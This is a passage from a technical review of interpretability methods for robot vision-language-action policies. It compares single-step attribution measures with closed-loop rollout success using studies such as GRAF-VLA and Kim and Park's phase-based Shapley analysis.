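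A single-step test changes an input and measures how much the next predicted action changes. A closed-loop test lets the robot carry out the resulting actions and records how the episode turns out. The two tests sometimes agree, as in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), which describes a robot policy that receives a plan with target positions for its movements. Erasing the planned endpoint changed the predicted actions only 0.6% as much as drawing new random noise did, and erasing all the endpoints in rollouts did not lower the success rate. After the developers changed how the plan enters the network, erasing the planned endpoint changed the predicted actions 42.6% as much as new noise did, and erasing all the endpoints lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points.

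Results on recorded steps can also be badly misleading about success in rollouts. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a small VLA with a version that receives no information about the position of its own arm. On recorded demonstrations, the second version's error was 0.93 to 1.03 times that of the first. In rollouts on LIBERO's Object suite, the second version succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the first.

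Two studies from late 2026 compare single-step and closed-loop measurements more systematically. One masks parts of the camera image, and the other replaces whole inputs during parts of an episode.

### Masking patches for one step or for a whole episode

*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) ranks the patches of a camera image by how much they contribute to the actions of Evo-1, a VLA with 0.77 billion parameters. Evo-1 generates 50 actions at a time by refining random noise in 32 steps. It carries out the first 15 actions, or 14 on LIBERO, before taking a new image.

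Attention weights determine how strongly each of these actions draws on each patch. The GRAF-VLA method multiplies an attention weight A by G, the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and sets negative products to zero:

Γ = max(0, G · A).

The method combines the results over all layers and refinement steps and adds a similar score from the vision-language model. A patch therefore ranks high if the network attends to it and this attention affects the output. The method measures this effect on the squared length of the network's output f, which a small change δ in f alters by about 2f·δ. If a patch changes only the direction of f, this product is zero and the patch gets no credit.

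Agrawal and colleagues compare it with Action-Guided Visual Pruning (AGVP), which uses attention weights without gradients. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed AGVP in *Look Before Acting* to discard unimportant parts of an image inside a policy, not to explain actions. They average attention over relatively early layers, where they found it concentrated on the robot arm and the object being handled. Agrawal and colleagues adapted AGVP to Evo-1 in two variants, one using only early layers and one using all layers.

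Both tests mask either the highest-ranked patches or all the others. In the single-step test, Evo-1 controls the robot using only unaltered images. Each time it takes a new image, the researchers also give it a masked copy and measure the distance between the two predictions. The test therefore uses states from Evo-1's ordinary rollouts rather than from expert trajectories, but it otherwise resembles masking under teacher forcing.

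In the closed-loop test, the robot acts on the masked images throughout the episode, and the method ranks the patches again in every new view. The test included ten episodes of each of the 50 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and ten of each of 40 LIBERO tasks.

### Opposite results on Meta-World

AGVP did slightly better than GRAF-VLA in the single-step test on Meta-World, which measures how far the predicted actions move when the top-ranked patches are masked. A larger distance means the masked patches had more influence on the prediction. With the top 20% of patches masked, the distance was 15.12 for AGVP's ranking and 14.75 for GRAF-VLA's. With 60% masked, the distances were 22.07 and 20.42.

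The closed-loop test reversed the order. The table shows success rates, so a lower rate means the ranking found patches the robot needed more.

| Benchmark and share of patches masked | Random patches | AGVP, early layers | AGVP, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 10% | 65.8% | 35.4% | 43.6% | 18.8% |
| Meta-World, 30% | 49.2% | 17.0% | 30.6% | 6.6% |
| Meta-World, 50% | 33.2% | 10.2% | 16.0% | 3.2% |
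| LIBERO, 10% | 84.5% | 41.5% | 54.2% | 59.5% |
| LIBERO, 30% | 80.5% | 1.2% | 12.8% | 5.2% |

Masking a random 10% of patches is the same treatment as keeping a random 90%, so the difference in success rate between the two runs gives an idea of the noise. Across the five such pairs on each benchmark, the success rates within a pair differed by at most 3.6 percentage points on Meta-World and 4.7 on LIBERO. GRAF-VLA's lead of 16.6 points with 10% masked is much larger.

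Agrawal and colleagues label the baseline in their single-step results "AGVP" without saying which variant it is. It is probably the one with early layers, which is closer to what Luo and colleagues published. The reversal on Meta-World holds for either variant, because GRAF-VLA beats both in the closed-loop test when 10 to 50% of patches are masked.

On LIBERO, whether the two tests agree does depend on which layers the single-step AGVP baseline used. AGVP was again slightly ahead of GRAF-VLA in the single-step test, with a distance of 5.87 against 5.36 at 40% masked. In the closed-loop test, AGVP's early-layer variant was also ahead when few patches were masked or kept. With only the top 30% of patches visible, the robot succeeded in 56.0% of episodes with the early-layer variant's ranking, 37.0% with GRAF-VLA's and only 17.0% with the all-layer variant's. So the tests broadly agree if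 the single-step baseline used early layers, but they disagree on LIBERO too if it used all layers.

GRAF-VLA also had an advantage in the closed-loop comparison. Agrawal and colleagues chose its settings by closed-loop success, with 30% masked or kept on Meta-World and 50% on LIBERO, but did not tune AGVP. The values they listed for GRAF-VLA's four settings allow 1,470 combinations. The final episodes used new random seeds, but the search had already covered all 50 Meta-World tasks. Some of the reversal may therefore come from tuning GRAF-VLA for the closed-loop test. Repeating both tests with GRAF-VLA's settings chosen by action distance would show how much.

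### How a smaller change can do more damage

The reversal is not necessarily an artefact of tuning. Suppose masking a patch of background shifts each of ten movements by 1 cm, while masking the handle of a cup shifts only one of them, the grasp, by 4 cm. The average shift is 1 cm for the background and 0.4 cm for the handle, so a single-step test ranks the background higher. If the grasp tolerates an error of 2 cm, the robot fails only when the handle is masked.

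Repeated errors also add up faster when they are all in the same direction. If the policy never corrects itself, 3 cm errors in random directions take the arm about 3√n cm off course after n predictions, while 1 cm errors in the same direction take it n cm off course. After 25 predictions, the arm is about 15 cm off course with the random errors and 25 cm off with the steady ones.

Another possible cause is that the distance includes movements the robot never makes. Agrawal and colleagues compare the predicted action sequences, and Evo-1 predicts 50 actions but executes 15. If the comparison included all 50, 70% of the compared actions could not have affected the episode.

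The tests differ in the states they use as well as in how they measure importance. In the single-step test, GRAF-VLA and AGVP rank patches in views from undisturbed rollouts. In the closed-loop test, they also rank patches in views that the robot reached because of earlier masking, perhaps after it had knocked over the object. Recording the action distances during the masked episodes as well would separate the effects of these two differences.

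Even the undisturbed rollouts probably include failures, since Agrawal and colleagues don't mention filtering for success. *Evo-1* (2025) gives the policy's success rate on Meta-World as 80.6%. An episode can last 400 steps, or 27 camera observations. If a success takes six observations and every failure runs to the step limit, failures supply about half of all observations. If the test averages within each episode first, as its description suggests, failures get about a fifth of the weight.

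Masking may disturb the policy regardless of what it hides. With a random 10% of patches masked, the success rate on Meta-World was 65.8%, compared with 80.6% for unaltered images. On LIBERO it was 84.5%, while *Evo-Depth* (2026) lists 94.8% for Evo-1 without masks. Agrawal and colleagues do not include success with unaltered images in their tables, so both unmasked rates come from other experiments and the losses are only approximate. Their random masks still allow a comparison between rankings that hide equally large parts of the image.

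### Dividing a successful rollout into phases

Kim and Park studied when each input matters, using OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks, ten each from the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. For each task they recorded one successful rollout and divided it into phases at points where the robot's actions changed.

An action has several channels, such as movement along one axis or the opening of the gripper. Kim and Park divide each channel by its standard deviation over the rollout. For each possible dividing point they then calculate

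C = √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · |average before − average after|,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of steps before and after that point. They keep the strongest dividing point in a channel if C exceeds 5. For example, if the gripper is open for the first 40 steps of an 80-step rollout and closed for the other 40, the scaled averages differ by 2 and C is √20 × 2, or about 8.9.

The policy produces eight actions from each set of inputs, so the researchers can replace an input only at every eighth step. They merge changes that occur close together in different channels and move each phase boundary to the nearest step where the policy receives new inputs, so a change at step 43 becomes a boundary at step 40. This gives three to six phases per task, most often five.

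The policy's four inputs are a view of the whole scene, a view from the wrist, the state of the arm and the instruction. A "block" is one input during one phase, so five phases give 20 blocks. To test a set of blocks, Kim and Park restart the episode from the same position, leave those blocks unaltered and replace all the others. In the main analysis, they replace a camera view with an average image, the arm's state with an average reading and the instruction with an empty string. The robot then acts until the episode ends. Unaltered inputs come from the new episode rather than the recording, so they reflect any changes that earlier replacements have caused in the scene.

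The phase boundaries stay at the same time steps in every repeat. If an early replacement slows the robot, the robot may still be reaching for the bowl when the carrying phase begins. The score for "wrist camera while carrying" would then partly measure how useful the camera is for reaching.

### Shapley values over phases

Let V(S) be the probability of success when only the blocks in the set S are unaltered. The Shapley value of block b, one of N blocks in the full set B, is

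φ_b = Σ_{S ⊆ B∖{b}} [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ V(S ∪ {b}) − V(S) ].

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the blocks in S come before b in a random order. The second is the gain in success from adding b to S.

Suppose there are only two blocks, the instruction in the opening phase and the wrist camera during the grasp. The robot succeeds only by luck unless it has both, so its success rate is 0 with neither, 0.1 with the instruction alone, 0.2 with the camera alone and 0.9 with both. The camera adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The instruction adds 0.1 or 0.7, so its value is 0.4. The two values sum to the whole gain of 0.9. Removing one block at a time from the complete set would give 0.8 for the camera and 0.7 for the instruction. Both of these include the benefit of combining the blocks, so their sum counts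 it twice.

Twenty blocks form more than a million sets, too many to test. Kim and Park instead draw 128 random orders per task, restore the blocks one at a time in each order, and run one episode for every set along the way. With 20 blocks, this takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 episodes. All 30 tasks take about 77,600 episodes. Kim and Park repeat the analysis with four kinds of replacement.

In artificial games where the exact values can be calculated, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03. That is accurate enough to find the most important blocks. But the values of 20 blocks add up to at most 1, an average of at most 0.05 per block, so the ranking of the less important blocks is uncertain.

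### What the phase scores predict

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases. In the Goal suite, the instruction contributed most in early phases, followed by the wrist camera and the arm's state. This would make sense for a policy that needs the instruction mainly to choose a task. The count of 25 tasks is less informative, because small errors in the scores can also change which input comes first. Kim and Park treat equal scores as a shared first place, and in 55 of the 92 recorded changes, inputs joined or left a tie while at least one input stayed in first place.

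A better test of the scores is whether they identify blocks the robot needs. Kim and Park replaced the top one to five blocks of each ranking and summarised the loss of success as a deletion score. They also kept only the top blocks and summarised how much success returned as an insertion score. Higher is better for both.

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all phases | 0.810 | 0.104 |
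| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Loss of success when one block is replaced | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the next action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The change in the next action, a single-step measure, has a clearly lower deletion score than the full Shapley method, but it still achieves about three quarters of that method's improvement over a random ranking. It is therefore a useful clue to what the robot needs, though not a substitute for running the episode.

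Kim and Park found no clear difference in deletion scores between replacing one block at a time and using Shapley values. Most of the improvement over the single-step ranking therefore seems to come from measuring success rather than from averaging over orders. For 20 blocks, replacing one at a time needs 21 conditions instead of 2,688 sampled sets, although each condition has to be repeated to get a reliable success rate. The Shapley values did better for insertion, but all the insertion scores are low because the robot rarely succeeds when most of its inputs are missing.

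The deletion test also gives the closed-loop rankings an advantage over the single-step ranking. Kim and Park calculated the closed-loop rankings from success rates and then tested them by success rate, with the same starting positions and replacements. Testing all the rankings from new starting positions would be fairer.

As with masked patches, a robot may fail because a replaced input is unfamiliar. Kim and Park repeated the attribution with grey, blurred and noisy images. The rank correlation between any two kinds of replacement was between 0.73 and 0.82, and their top three blocks overlapped by 86 to 93%. They acknowledge the size of the scores depends on the replacement and may reflect distribution shift, so they emphasise the ranking. But they describe alternative replacements only for the two cameras. They seem to have replaced the arm's state and the instruction in the same way every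 time, which would make the rankings agree more than they otherwise might. All four kinds of image are also unlike a normal camera view, so agreement between them does not rule out a shared effect of unfamiliarity.

### Succeeding by a different path

Replacing an early input can push the arm off its original path without making the task fail. Kim and Park therefore measured two kinds of recovery. In behavioural recovery, a later input helps bring the gripper back towards its original path. In functional recovery, the later input contributes more to success when the early one is missing.

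For example, suppose the robot always succeeds when it has all its inputs. Replacing only a late camera view lowers the success rate to 95%, replacing only an early view lowers it to 80%, and replacing both lowers it to 30%. The late view therefore adds 5 percentage points to the success rate when the early view is available and 50 when it is not. The functional recovery is the difference, 45 points.

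Among pairs of blocks that seemed able to substitute for each other, functional recovery (the robot completes the task) occurred in 81.3% of cases, averaged over tasks. In 62.5%, it occurred without behavioural recovery (the robot returns to its original path). Distance from a successful path is therefore a poor measure of whether an input mattered.

The 81.3% is less surprising given that Kim and Park selected these pairs because the later block had seemed more useful without the earlier one, and functional recovery measures nearly the same thing. They acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a separate finding. They also compare positions at the same time step, so a robot that follows the original path two seconds late counts as off it. Behavioural recovery occurred in half of the control pairs, whose blocks barely affected each other, which is another reason to give little weight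 to a return to the path.

### What starting from a success leaves out

OpenVLA-OFT usually succeeds on LIBERO, so requiring one successful rollout excludes little. A weak policy, such as the Baseline agent on ALFRED, may have no successful rollout to divide into phases.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) also takes its states from successful rollouts, one per model, on a LIBERO-Object task. It then changes the instruction at the recorded states and compares the predicted actions. All instructions are compared on the same states, as they would be with an expert trajectory, but the policy reached these states itself.

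Kim and Park's repeated episodes contain many failures because most of them run with several inputs missing. The researchers caused these failures by replacing inputs, so the failures may not resemble those the policy produces with all its inputs intact.

Kim and Park leave failed trajectories to future work. The formula could be applied to them, but the values would mean something different. The values add up to the success rate with all inputs minus the success rate with none. If the robot fails in both cases, the sum is zero, but individual inputs can still have positive or negative values. Suppose the robot succeeds 60% of the time with only the wrist camera and always fails with any other set of inputs. The wrist camera then gets +0.3 and the scene camera −0.3, which would suggest that the scene camera misleads the policy.

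Dividing a failed rollout into phases would be harder. If the policy keeps sending the arm the same command, there are no change points, so the whole stuck period would become a single phase. If the arm moves back and forth, the result might be several phases that don't correspond to stages of the task.

### Activations from 50 rollouts per task

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, used many more rollouts per task, collecting activations from OpenVLA and π0.5 in 50 rollouts of each task in the four LIBERO suites. They trained sparse autoencoders on these activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then looked for features that affect what the robot does.

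They don't mention keeping only successful rollouts, and they store a success label with the recorded moments. OpenVLA succeeded in 68.0% of their test episodes, so roughly 16 of its 50 rollouts per task were probably failures. In an appendix, they train a classifier to predict whether a rollout succeeded from its average activations, which requires recordings of failures. With the autoencoder's features, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 79 to 93%, depending on the suite. But failed rollouts usually last longer, so the classifier may partly detect a long stuck period rather than an early cause of failure.

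Most of these stuck steps have little influence on the next stage of the method, which summarises the gripper's path by the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stay close to the real path. An arm at rest adds hardly any points, however long it rests. The researchers then group similar points into events, such as a grasp or a release, and discard events that occur in fewer than half of a task's rollouts. They therefore discard any event that happens only in failures, unless the policy fails at least half the time.

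Jin and colleagues ranked features in several ways, two of which were by average activation close to events and by average activation over all steps of all rollouts, including any stuck ones. For OpenVLA, the top five features in these two rankings overlapped by 95% (19 of 20 across the four suites), so the choice of states made almost no difference to which features ranked highest. The result concerns how active a feature is, not how much an input contributes to an action, but it is a rare direct comparison of averages over all rollout steps and over selected steps.

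A third ranking puts first the features whose activation changes at an event, for example by rising when the gripper closes. Its top five had almost no overlap with the other two rankings. Switching off these features one at a time lowered OpenVLA's average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%. The rate was about 64% with features from the other two rankings switched off, and 68.7% with random features switched off. For this policy, the timing of a feature's activity was a better guide to its importance than its average activation.

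The study also includes clear cases where the action changed but the outcome did not. Amplifying one feature in π0.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and amplifying another on a different task added 7.2 cm. The robot still completed all 30 trials of the first task and all 20 of the second.

The effect also depends on how long the change lasts. Jin and colleagues took 12 tasks and, for each, 15 starting positions from which π0.5 had succeeded. The average success rate was 83.9% when they switched off a selected feature for about the last 10 steps before the expected completion, 71.1% when they did so for the last 30 steps, and 16.7% when they did so for the whole episode. They warn that a lasting change may take the policy into states it rarely visits otherwise. Masking a robot's images for a whole episode could do the same, so a large drop in success may reflect both the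 importance of the missing input and the policy's difficulty in unfamiliar states.

### Restarting from failed rollouts

Researchers can separate these two causes in a simulator by restoring a state from a failed rollout and letting a different policy continue. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this with their VLA and the version that does not receive the arm's position. They saved states from shortly before and during the grasp, in successful rollouts of the full policy and failed rollouts of the other version. Both policies then continued from each state, with 36 attempts for each combination.

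| State saved from | Full policy succeeds | Policy without arm position succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy's success, before the grasp | 100.0% | 38.9% |
| Other policy's failure, before the grasp | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| Full policy's success, at the grasp | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Other policy's failure, at the grasp | 91.7% | 5.6% |

The full policy could nearly always finish the task from the states in failed rollouts. The policy without the arm's position did much better when it took over from a successful rollout than from a failed one. Its failures therefore came both from the states it had reached and from the actions it took from them.

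Attribution could compare the two policies on the same saved states. The comparison would work even if the policy that failed had never succeeded, as long as a simulator can restore its states and another policy or a person can finish the task from them.
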